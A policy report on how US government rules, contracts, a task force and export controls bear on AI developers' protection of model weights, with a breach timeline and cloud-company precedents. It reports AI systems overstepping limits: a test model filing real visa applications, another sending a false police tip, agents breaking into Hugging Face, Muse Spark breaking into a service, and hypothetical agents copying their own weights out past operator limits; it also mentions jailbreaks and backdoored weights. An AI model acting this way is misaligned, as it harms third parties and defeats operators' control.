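The current clause wouldn't cover most model weights, because developers don't produce them for Pentagon contracts. If spies stole weights from a system that held no covered defence information, the clause wouldn't require the developer to report the theft. That could change if the developer retrained a copy on restricted military data, because the new weights might then count as covered defence information.

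Congress went further in section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025. The text, as given in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security for the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then require companies to follow the framework, by changing its contract rules or taking similar action. The requirement would cover companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, including cloud companies.

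The rules expressly require contractors to protect model weights, as well as source code, training data and details of the methods used to develop the system. They therefore cover the know-how that a bandwidth cap can't protect. The protection must be proportionate to the risk from theft or tampering. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, must offer protection similar to that of the government's "national security systems", such as those used for intelligence and military command.

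Section 1513 could reach well beyond the copy of a model that a developer sells to the Pentagon, because the definition covers "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying the system. If the military buys the same model as other customers, the Pentagon could argue that the rules also cover the developer's training cluster and commercial copies. The developer could answer that Congress told the Pentagon to tailor the requirements narrowly and to weigh the downside of slowing AI development, but the law leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

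Crowell's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes the provision as adding AI security to both the contract rules and the certification programme. That plan was reasonable in January, but by July the Pentagon had suspended the next phase of the certification programme, which the AI framework is supposed to extend.

The law required the Pentagon to update Congress within 180 days, by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for finishing the framework. By early December, the Pentagon had apparently published neither the framework nor a matching contract rule. A companion provision, section 1512, covers the security of the Pentagon's own AI and required a report by August 31. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that month, noted that the Pentagon still owed Congress the report.

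The act for fiscal 2027 has no confirmed successor to section 1513. According to LawAI, the committee versions cover autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. The procurement provisions could still affect security requirements, so a developer negotiating a military contract should check the final text.

These requirements would apply only through contracts, so a developer with no Pentagon business could ignore section 1513. A developer that wants the business should ask early which of its systems the rules would cover. Running the military's copy of its model on separate machines may limit how many are covered.

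### What the Super Intelligence Force told developers

In October 2026 the White House began to demand breach reports from developers without military contracts. President Trump had set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

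Its first case involved a model's misbehaviour rather than espionage. Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

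The task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

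Theft of weights would clearly count as a breach. But according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the task force has no statutory authority, and its first formal meeting on October 15 didn't cover any new laws or rules. That meeting started a 120-day work period that runs until mid-February 2027.

The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which recommends ten voluntary practices for developers, including preserving evidence and notifying the government. It concentrates on "control incidents", in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets around its operator's limits. A foreign hacker who steals weights causes an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but an agent that copied its own weights to an outside server without instructions would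 cause a control incident. The agencies advise developers to monitor the channels an agent could use to do this.

By November 12, Michael could report progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). At the end of that month, developers were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

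The task force offered developers nothing in return for their reports, so reporting is not a traded concession. A developer that did not report would break no federal law that the task force enforces. However, after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, a company might report out of fear, which would make reporting closer to an imposed concession.

Governments have good reasons to want the reports. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed recent incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. State law doesn't always require disclosure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials decided the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's law covers theft of weights only if it results in death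 or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a leading model without the developer having to report it under that law.

A developer should still be careful about who reads its report. A candid account of what failed and when engineers knew would help other developers prevent breaches, but as Hoefer points out, it would also help anyone who wanted to sue or prosecute the company. This task force includes Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies; Michael, whose department buys AI; and Ferguson, whose commission can take companies to court over poor security.

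Under the Pentagon's rules, a contractor's report of an incident doesn't by itself count as evidence that its security was inadequate. A developer should ask for at least this protection in any reporting agreement. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, a centre set up through the Department of Homeland Security where developers and security agencies would exchange information about threats. Developers would then receive information in return for what they reported.

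### A breach of a weight server, hour by hour

Suppose a developer with a Pentagon contract keeps its best commercial model on the same server as a version retrained for the military on restricted engineering data. The breach-reporting clause covers that server because it holds the retrained version.

At 2 a.m. on a Monday, monitoring software flags a large outbound transfer. The attackers have been sending data at 1 gigabit a second for 40 minutes, so they have already sent 300 gigabytes, or 15% of the commercial weight file.

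| Time since the alert | What the developer does | What the government learns | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Cuts the connection | Nothing | Everything |
| Hour 1 | Isolates the server without wiping it; starts copying disks and traffic records | Nothing | Everything |
| Hour 6 | Finds that the attackers used an engineer's password and reached two more machines | Nothing | Everything |
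| Hour 10 | Calls the FBI, which it isn't obliged to do | Whatever the developer chooses to say | Anything the FBI has no legal order for |
| Hour 30 | Confirms that the military model was exposed | Nothing more yet | The details, until the report is due |
| Hour 72 | Files its report with the Pentagon | The contract affected, the method of attack and the known losses | Matters unrelated to the incident |
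| Hour 73 | Sends the attackers' software to the Cyber Crime Center | How the attackers' tools work | The rest of the server's contents, for now |
| Day 5 | Receives a request for the disk images and access to equipment | Logs, accounts, network layout and possibly the weights | Systems that the attackers didn't reach, unless the investigators need them |
| Day 93 | May delete the images if the Pentagon hasn't asked for them | Nothing more | Whatever the Pentagon didn't request |

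The deadline is Thursday at 2 a.m. if the developer counts from the alert. Under the clause, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. It is unclear from the clause whether a suspicious alert counts as discovery, so counting from the alert is safer. The developer also needs a particular digital certificate to file the report and should get it well in advance.

While the developer handled the paperwork in the first days, investigators would also have to check weeks of older traffic, because the attackers might have taken the other 85% slowly enough to avoid an alert. The attackers might also have altered the model, for example by adding the kind of hidden behaviour that Banerjee and Aarne describe, so the developer should compare the file with a trusted copy before anyone uses it again.

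The developer would face its hardest decision on day 5. The clause requires it to preserve images of the affected systems, and an image of a weight server contains the weights. If the Pentagon asked for the image, the developer could give the government a full copy of its best commercial model, even though the thieves may have taken only 15% of it.

The clause has no exception for weights. The developer could argue that investigators need the logs and the attackers' traces, not the model, and offer a cryptographic fingerprint to show whether the file had changed. That argument is fairly strong against requests for extra information and equipment, which the clause limits to what is necessary for forensic analysis. It is weaker against requests for the images, because a contractor must supply everything it preserved if the Pentagon requests it for a damage assessment.

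The Pentagon may also share the information it receives with counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies, with organisations that help investigate, and with others for national security purposes. It must protect the developer's trade secrets and try to leave them out of anything it passes on. It may use the 72-hour report more widely, for any lawful government purpose. The developer should therefore answer the required questions accurately and leave out anything the form doesn't ask for, such as plans for its next model.

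If the server had held only the commercial model and the attackers had reached no Pentagon data elsewhere, the breach-reporting clause wouldn't apply, and the Pentagon would have no contractual right to the images. The task force would still expect an immediate report, but the developer could decide what to put in it.

A developer whose shares trade publicly in the United States must also disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important, unless the attorney general allows a delay to protect national security or public safety. Developers that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to report a serious breach, including theft of weights, within five days.

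In that second case, the developer could let FBI or NSA investigators examine the server on its premises, with the weights removed or encrypted, and in return ask them to identify the attackers and say whether the same group had reached other developers. To keep that option, it should put military models on separate servers from the start. If it can't, it should get the Pentagon to agree in the contract that investigators will examine any server holding weights on site and leave without a copy of the model.

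## What cloud companies gave governments and what they got

Cloud companies resemble AI developers more closely than most defence contractors do. They serve the public from huge commercial data centres, and foreign spies have attacked them repeatedly. They also host many developers' models, so their agreements with governments can affect a developer that never signed one.

| Case | What the company gave | What it got | What remains undisclosed or unknown |
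|---|---|---|---|
| Google and the NSA, 2010 | Reportedly, information about an attack | Reportedly, help with analysing it | Whether they reached an agreement, and on what terms |
| Amazon and the CIA, 2013 | A separate cloud, cleared staff, inspection | Up to $600 million | The detailed security terms |
| Microsoft email theft, 2023 | Briefings for a government review; later, free security logs | A warning from a government customer | How the hackers got Microsoft's key |
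| Microsoft's "digital escorts", 2025 | American supervisors for foreign engineers; later, an end to work from China | Federal cloud business worth billions | Whether anyone abused the access |

### Google asks the NSA for help

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had attacked its network from China. The hackers had targeted its source code and the email accounts of human rights activists. Google approached the NSA shortly afterwards, according to a Washington Post report relayed by The Daily Beast.

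*Grab your tinfoil hats! Google teams up with the NSA* (Weintraub, 2010) relayed from the same report that Google and the NSA were finalising an agreement for the agency to help analyse the attack. The NSA would not see users' searches or email accounts, and Google would not share proprietary data, according to CRN's *Google Deal With NSA Raises Privacy Questions*. Neither Google nor the NSA confirmed the agreement or these terms.

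If the reports are right, this is the closest of the four cases to a traded concession. Google would have given the NSA traces of the attack, such as the hackers' software, and the NSA could have compared them with what it knew about Chinese spies. Nobody has said publicly what the NSA found or how long the arrangement lasted.

The privacy group EPIC filed a freedom of information request about any relationship between the NSA and Google. The NSA acknowledged working with "a broad range of commercial partners", according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, but would neither confirm nor deny a relationship with Google, and EPIC sued and lost.

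In its 2012 opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, reproduced on FindLaw, the appeals court relied on a 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold information about its activities. The court held that those activities include a relationship with any private company, whichever side made contact first. It added that companies might hesitate to ask for help if their requests could become public.

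A developer can therefore ask the NSA for help with little risk that a records request will reveal that it did. But its customers can't use such a request to check what the developer gave in return. The ruling limits what the NSA has to release and doesn't stop the company from talking, although a confidentiality agreement might. A developer should settle what it may disclose before it accepts help.

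In January 2010 Google also began encrypting all Gmail traffic by default. Users had previously had to turn encryption on themselves. Over the next few years Google rebuilt its internal security in a project called BeyondCorp.

Most companies at the time trusted anyone already on the office network, so an attacker who took over one laptop could reach many other systems. Google stopped doing this and put its internal applications behind a gateway that checks who the employee is and whether Google manages the device and considers it safe. A stolen password is therefore of little use on an unknown computer.

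Google later required staff to use physical security keys. In 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since early 2017.

Google has described BeyondCorp in public papers since 2014, so a developer can copy it without a government's help. The design offers less protection against a bribed engineer or an unknown flaw in an approved laptop. But it probably did more for Google's long-term security than the NSA's analysis of one attack could have.

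### Amazon builds a cloud for the CIA

In 2013 the CIA chose Amazon for a cloud contract worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM, which had offered a lower price, protested, but Amazon won in court that October. The service opened to the US intelligence agencies in 2014.

Amazon essentially built a copy of its commercial cloud on government premises, cut off from the public internet. The people who ran it needed security clearances. In 2017 Amazon opened another separate region, this one for data classified as Secret.

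The CIA contract also helped Amazon compete for larger ones. The Pentagon awarded a single $10 billion cloud contract to Microsoft in 2019, then cancelled it in 2021 after a legal challenge from Amazon. In December 2022 it instead chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion of work.

The Pentagon assigns each cloud system an "impact level" based on how much harm a breach could do. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because the Pentagon merged them into other levels. The scale doesn't cover Top Secret systems, which follow separate rules.

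| Impact level | Information | Separation from other customers | Staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-risk | Shared commercial cloud | Basic background checks |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | Strong separation by software | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified, including some national security systems | Machines physically separate from those of non-government customers | The same |
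| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Machines also separate from unclassified systems | US citizens with clearances |

The Pentagon's standard cloud contract clause gives government inspectors physical access to any company site that holds government data and lets them speak to the staff who work on the contract. The company must normally keep the data in the United States, and it must promptly tell the Pentagon if a third party asks for the data.

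Amazon made all these concessions to win business, so they are contractual. Neither Amazon nor the CIA has published the detailed security terms. It isn't known whether the CIA gives Amazon threat intelligence that also helps protect Amazon's commercial customers, so a developer that rents from Amazon can't assume it has that protection.

### Hackers steal a key and the State Department notices

In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

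The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest account of that intrusion. The board, a panel of officials and private experts, investigated serious cyber incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It noted that security companies link the hackers behind the intrusion to the campaign that hit Google in 2009.

When a user logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a piece of data that proves the login was genuine, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens without stealing anyone's password.

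Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put it off. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw also let it open business and government accounts. Together they gave the hackers access to almost any mailbox on the service worldwide.

The State Department noticed first, when its security team saw unusual access to the department's mail on June 15. The next day the team received several alerts from a rule it had written, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched a log of mailbox access. The department had this log only because it had bought Microsoft's premium service.

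The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and earlier ones had been false alarms, but the department investigated and called Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft took until June 26 to discover that the hackers were using forged tokens. It then examined 46 theories of how the key was stolen, including that an insider took it or that the hackers used a secret quantum computer.

The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft published a likely cause in September 2023. It admitted to the board in November that this account was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024. By then it still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key.

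Microsoft gave the board extensive briefings and documents, though the board had no power to demand them. Microsoft also agreed, under government pressure, to provide more of its logs for free. It made neither concession in exchange for protection. The government's useful contribution was as a customer that read its own logs carefully, which a private company could also have done.

The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so a developer may not get such a candid account if the same thing happens to its host.

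The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. In six weeks, they could have copied about 23% of a 2-terabyte weight file over a 1-megabit connection, or about 90% if they had first shrunk the file to a quarter of its size. The developer would need someone reading its logs to notice the copying in time.

### Engineers in China and escorts in America

For nearly a decade, Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain sensitive Pentagon systems, as *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* revealed (Dudley and Burke, 2025).

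The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world. It got round the rule by hiring "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer abroad described a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the Pentagon's cloud. The systems they worked on held the government's most sensitive unclassified information, according to ProPublica, the non-profit newsroom that exposed the practice.

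Many escorts didn't understand the commands well enough to spot a harmful one. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said. Around 2016 a project manager helping to recruit escorts warned Microsoft that the low pay wouldn't attract people with the right skills. A former Microsoft vice-president who helped design the system replied that audit logs and other safeguards left little risk.

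Microsoft said that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" about two-thirds of the way through, but it didn't mention China or foreign engineers. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan.

Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, the outside firm that assessed its compliance, as the rules allow. Kratos denied that the payment influenced its work. Either way, the assessment didn't alert senior Pentagon officials to the engineers in China.

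The Pentagon acted quickly once the story was public:

- In July 2025 Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems.
- In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a formal letter about a "breach of trust", ordered an outside audit and told other software suppliers to end any Chinese involvement in Pentagon clouds, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*.
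- In September the Pentagon barred staff from adversarial countries. It also required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise, and companies to log each command with the escorted engineer's country of origin, ProPublica reported.
- In December Congress banned anyone based in China and other adversarial countries from accessing the Pentagon's clouds, according to ProPublica.

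Microsoft had made a contractual concession and met it on paper. After the exposure it faced an imposed one.

Hegseth also asked Pentagon experts to find out whether the engineers had damaged any code, but the department has apparently not published an answer. Amazon and Google declined to say on the record whether they used escorts too. Microsoft confirmed a similar arrangement in a cloud for other government customers, according to ProPublica.

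In 2024 federal reviewers complained that Microsoft hadn't properly explained how another of its cloud products protected data as it moved between servers, but they approved the product anyway, according to Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*. Government approval of a cloud host therefore doesn't prove that a developer's weights are safe there.

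### What the host agrees to on the developer's behalf

Government cloud rules protect government data held in separate systems, but developers usually keep their most valuable weights in the commercial systems they use to serve the public. A cloud company can therefore follow every rule for impact level 6 in one building while its engineers abroad maintain a developer's servers in another.

A developer could ask to keep its weights in a region built like the classified cloud regions, with dedicated machines and cleared staff. Like the SL5 design, this would suit only a model used inside the company. If the region also followed the staffing rules for level 6, the developer would have to keep its non-citizen researchers out. Most developers would do better to copy the useful parts, such as dedicated machines and detailed logs, on commercial premises.

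The host may also accept obligations that the developer never discussed with the government. Section 1513's security rules for military AI, for example, will cover hosts as well as developers. If the host agrees to inspections of a data centre that also holds the developer's commercial weights, the developer may find out only afterwards.

| What the host controls | Risk to the developer | What to ask for in the hosting contract |
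|---|---|---|
| Maintenance staff | Someone runs a harmful command that nobody present understands | A list of the countries they work from; qualified supervisors; a log of each command |
| Login and encryption keys | A thief uses the host's key to open the developer's storage | Encryption with keys that only the developer controls |
| Security logs | The developer can't see a theft in progress | Full access logs, with no premium charge |
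| Government inspections | Inspectors reach machines that hold commercial weights | Separate machines for government work; notice of visits |
| Legal demands for data | The host complies and the developer never finds out | Prompt notice unless the law forbids it |

The Pentagon already gets a version of the last promise from its cloud suppliers. A developer that spends billions with the same companies has a good chance of getting it too.

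Developer-held keys protect only stored files. To keep the host out while the model runs, the developer also needs protected chips like those the SL5 draft calls for. The developer should also check that the host's administrator account can't change who receives the keys, because a thief with access to that account could then change it too.

### Does help with defence open a door to surveillance?

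The NSA defends networks and also spies on foreigners through American companies, so a developer may worry that asking for help with defense will lead to surveillance. The main law here is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies require companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States without a warrant for each person.

According to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), agencies use this surveillance power on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. They also collect messages that Americans exchange with them. A company can challenge an order in a special court but otherwise has to comply, so this concession is imposed.

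Section 702 expired in June 2026 after the House failed to pass a short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The expiry has changed little so far. Existing court orders let the agencies continue collecting until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026), and companies still have to comply.

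In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees were trying to renew the law before the new Congress began. Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups, who have long wanted a warrant requirement, opposed renewing it without major reforms. A developer that signs a hosting contract now should plan for the power to continue beyond March, perhaps with new limits.

These duties can fall on the host as well as the developer. In April 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which can include data-centre operators. The government could send an order to the host, and the developer might never hear of it. It is less clear whether a foreign user's chat with an AI model counts as a communication under the law. Section 702 gives the NSA no obvious right to demand a copy of a developer's weights, because the developer's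 own model isn't a foreigner's message.

Google's history suggests that a developer can receive a surveillance order whether or not it accepts the NSA's help. An NSA slide leaked by Edward Snowden dates the start of collection from Google under the PRISM programme, which relied on Section 702, to January 2009. That was about a year before Google reportedly approached the agency about the Chinese attack. Google denied that it had given the government direct access to its servers.

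A company that accepts an intelligence agency's help has no guarantee that the agency won't spy on it. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing other Snowden documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart had secretly tapped the private links between Google's data centres abroad. Google was already encrypting those links and sped up the work. No public evidence shows that the NSA used what it learned from helping Google, but an agency that has studied a company's network to help defend it would find that network easier to spy on.

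A developer can reduce that risk by giving the NSA the attackers' software and the relevant logs, without user data or a full map of its network. The developer should also get the agency's written promise to use this material only for defence, although it would be unlikely to find out if the agency broke that promise.

A developer that receives surveillance orders also has to keep them secret. The hackers who attacked Google in 2009 reportedly gained access to a database of court orders for surveillance of its users, which China could have used to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The developer should keep such orders off its ordinary office network and let very few employees see them.

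## Giving agencies access before release and a say over research

A government learns about a developer's staff and network through clearances, inspections and breach reports. With early access, officials also see what the developer is about to sell. They may then want to influence when it goes on sale, who gets it first or what the researchers study next. By December 2026 American agencies had done all of these things.

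| What the government gets | Dated case | Why the developer went along |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | CAISI agreements, first signed in 2024 and extended to more companies on May 5, 2026 | Voluntary; the developer gets the findings |
| Access up to 30 days early | Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary on paper |
| Help in choosing early users | OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026 | A government request, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic |
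| Withdrawal of a model | Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on June 12, 2026 | Imposed by law |
| Control over a line of research | Cryptography pauses from October 2026 | An NSA request; nobody has said what refusal would have cost |

No public evidence shows that any developer got help protecting its weights in return for these concessions, some of which could make the weights easier to steal.

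### Testing by CAISI

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has the longest record of early access. In 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models.

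Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because a tester learns little about whether a model could help design a biological weapon if it refuses to answer. A spy would also prefer these versions, because they would not have to remove the refusals.

A developer that chooses CAISI to avoid the intelligence agencies may still have to deal with them. Evaluators from across the government can take part in the tests, and a task force of national security specialists called TRAINS regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Classified networks normally have no internet connection, so testers there can't query a model on the developer's own machines. Someone has to install a copy of the model on the classified network, which gives the developer another set of weights to worry about on a network it doesn't run.

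In return, the developer learns about its model's dangerous abilities from people who know about weapons and hacking, and can fix problems before release. NIST also mentioned research on AI security but announced no help with protecting weights.

These tests continued after June, but the public has learned less about them. About a week after the president signed the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites.

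### Section 3 of the June order

The June 2 order moved the most important decision, which models are covered, from CAISI to the NSA. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting the national cyber director, the White House science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to find out how close its model came to the threshold.

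A developer can ask whether a model qualifies, but Tillipman points out that the NSA director doesn't have to wait for a request. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Those 30 days come before the partners get the model. The public usually gets it after the partners do, so the public's wait can be longer than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. An earlier draft of the order would have allowed 90 days.

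The White House promised developers that agencies' access to their models would come with appropriate rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rule on use may matter most to a developer, because an agency that tests a model's hacking ability may also want to use the model for hacking.

However, the order leaves the content of these rules to the agencies, and under section 5 nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. If an agency lost a copy of the weights, the developer would have to rely on other laws or on a contract. The developer should therefore get the protections it needs into a signed agreement before giving anyone access.

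Section 3 also says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. That limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The framework only invited companies have seen

Officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4, and the companies agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework and will share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

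Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's terms, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, and people from several agencies will review them.

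During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the developer would lose some use of its best model for up to 30 days, including for research. The weights would be safer during that time because fewer insiders could reach them, but a developer can limit its staff's access without giving the government a model to test.

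The secrecy has drawn complaints from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to run the process in public.

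Semafor's milder explanation is that officials have little to hide yet because they are still working out how to evaluate these models. The missing definitions support that explanation. But it shouldn't reassure developers much, because vague rules let officials decide each case as they like.

### A government copy is another copy to steal

An agency with early access may hold models that no one else outside the developers has seen. How the developer provides that access determines what a spy could steal from the agency.

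| How testers use the model | What a spy could steal from the government | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Over a connection to the developer's machines | Login details, test questions and results | Watch the traffic and close the account |
| On the developer's premises | Notes and results that testers take away | Watch the testers and check what leaves |
| On a copy in a government facility | The weights | Very little once the copy has left |

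If five developers each gave the NSA a copy of their newest model, a foreign intelligence service could steal all five by breaching the NSA alone. The NSA is probably harder to break into than any of the developers, but five models are worth a much bigger effort than one, and insiders have taken secrets from both the NSA and the CIA.

Tillipman raises the same concern about giving one institution access to every covered model. Under the proposed alternative, no single organisation would hold every model. CAISI would publish a common method, accredited outside testers would apply it, and the NSA would separately supply secret threat information.

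More organisations would handle the models, though, and a small testing company is an easier target than the NSA. Testers also make mistakes. Nolan describes how Irregular, a security company, misconfigured a cyber evaluation and gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then broke into another company's service and made unauthorised changes.

A developer should keep the weights on its own machines and let testers connect to them, whichever testers it accepts. The test results would still be at risk, because a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be valuable to an attacker with only a customer account.

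### Commerce takes two models off the market

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as its more restricted Mythos 5, three days before the government acted against both. Officials had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the release, according to Axios reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

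Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and shut both models off for everyone in response. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

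The reported reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), Amazon had sent the administration a report on one, and the White House became concerned about China's access to Mythos 5. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers also had concerns, and that the Commerce Department cited the risk of "diversion", meaning that an export ends up with someone who shouldn't have it. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems.

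The government was therefore worried about what users could do with the models, which better protection for the weights would not have addressed.

Anthropic disputed the evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known bugs that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases by all the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

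Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers also objected to the ban because it hindered their defensive work. The government may have had better evidence than it showed Anthropic. It hasn't published any, so outsiders can't judge whether the risk justified the order.

On June 26 the department let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that full access returned on July 1. The letter that lifted the controls relied on several promises from Anthropic:

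- to look for security risks and report them
- to work with the government on how it releases current and future models
- to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos

Anthropic also promised government partners pre-release access, according to The Decoder. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

Anthropic made these promises while it was trying to end a penalty, so they are closer to imposed concessions than to voluntary ones. Through an 18-day dispute, the government gained a say over the release of models Anthropic had not yet built. None of the reported terms gives Anthropic help against spies.

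### OpenAI limits a launch

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but at the government's request it launched to a small group of partners instead. At the time, most customers still couldn't use Anthropic's two models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" on social media, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

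Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted them, and PYMNTS says the administration approved them. The difference matters to a developer because an official who only receives a list of early customers can't keep a rival's client or a political opponent off it.

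### Whether this amounts to licensing

Writing in the law publication Lawfare, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, on what the unpublished framework leaves unclear). Conner argues more fully for the think tank that the steps together created a licence, though no single one did. Officials now set the standards, influence who gets a model early and decide when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, every other developer has to take seriously a request to delay a launch.

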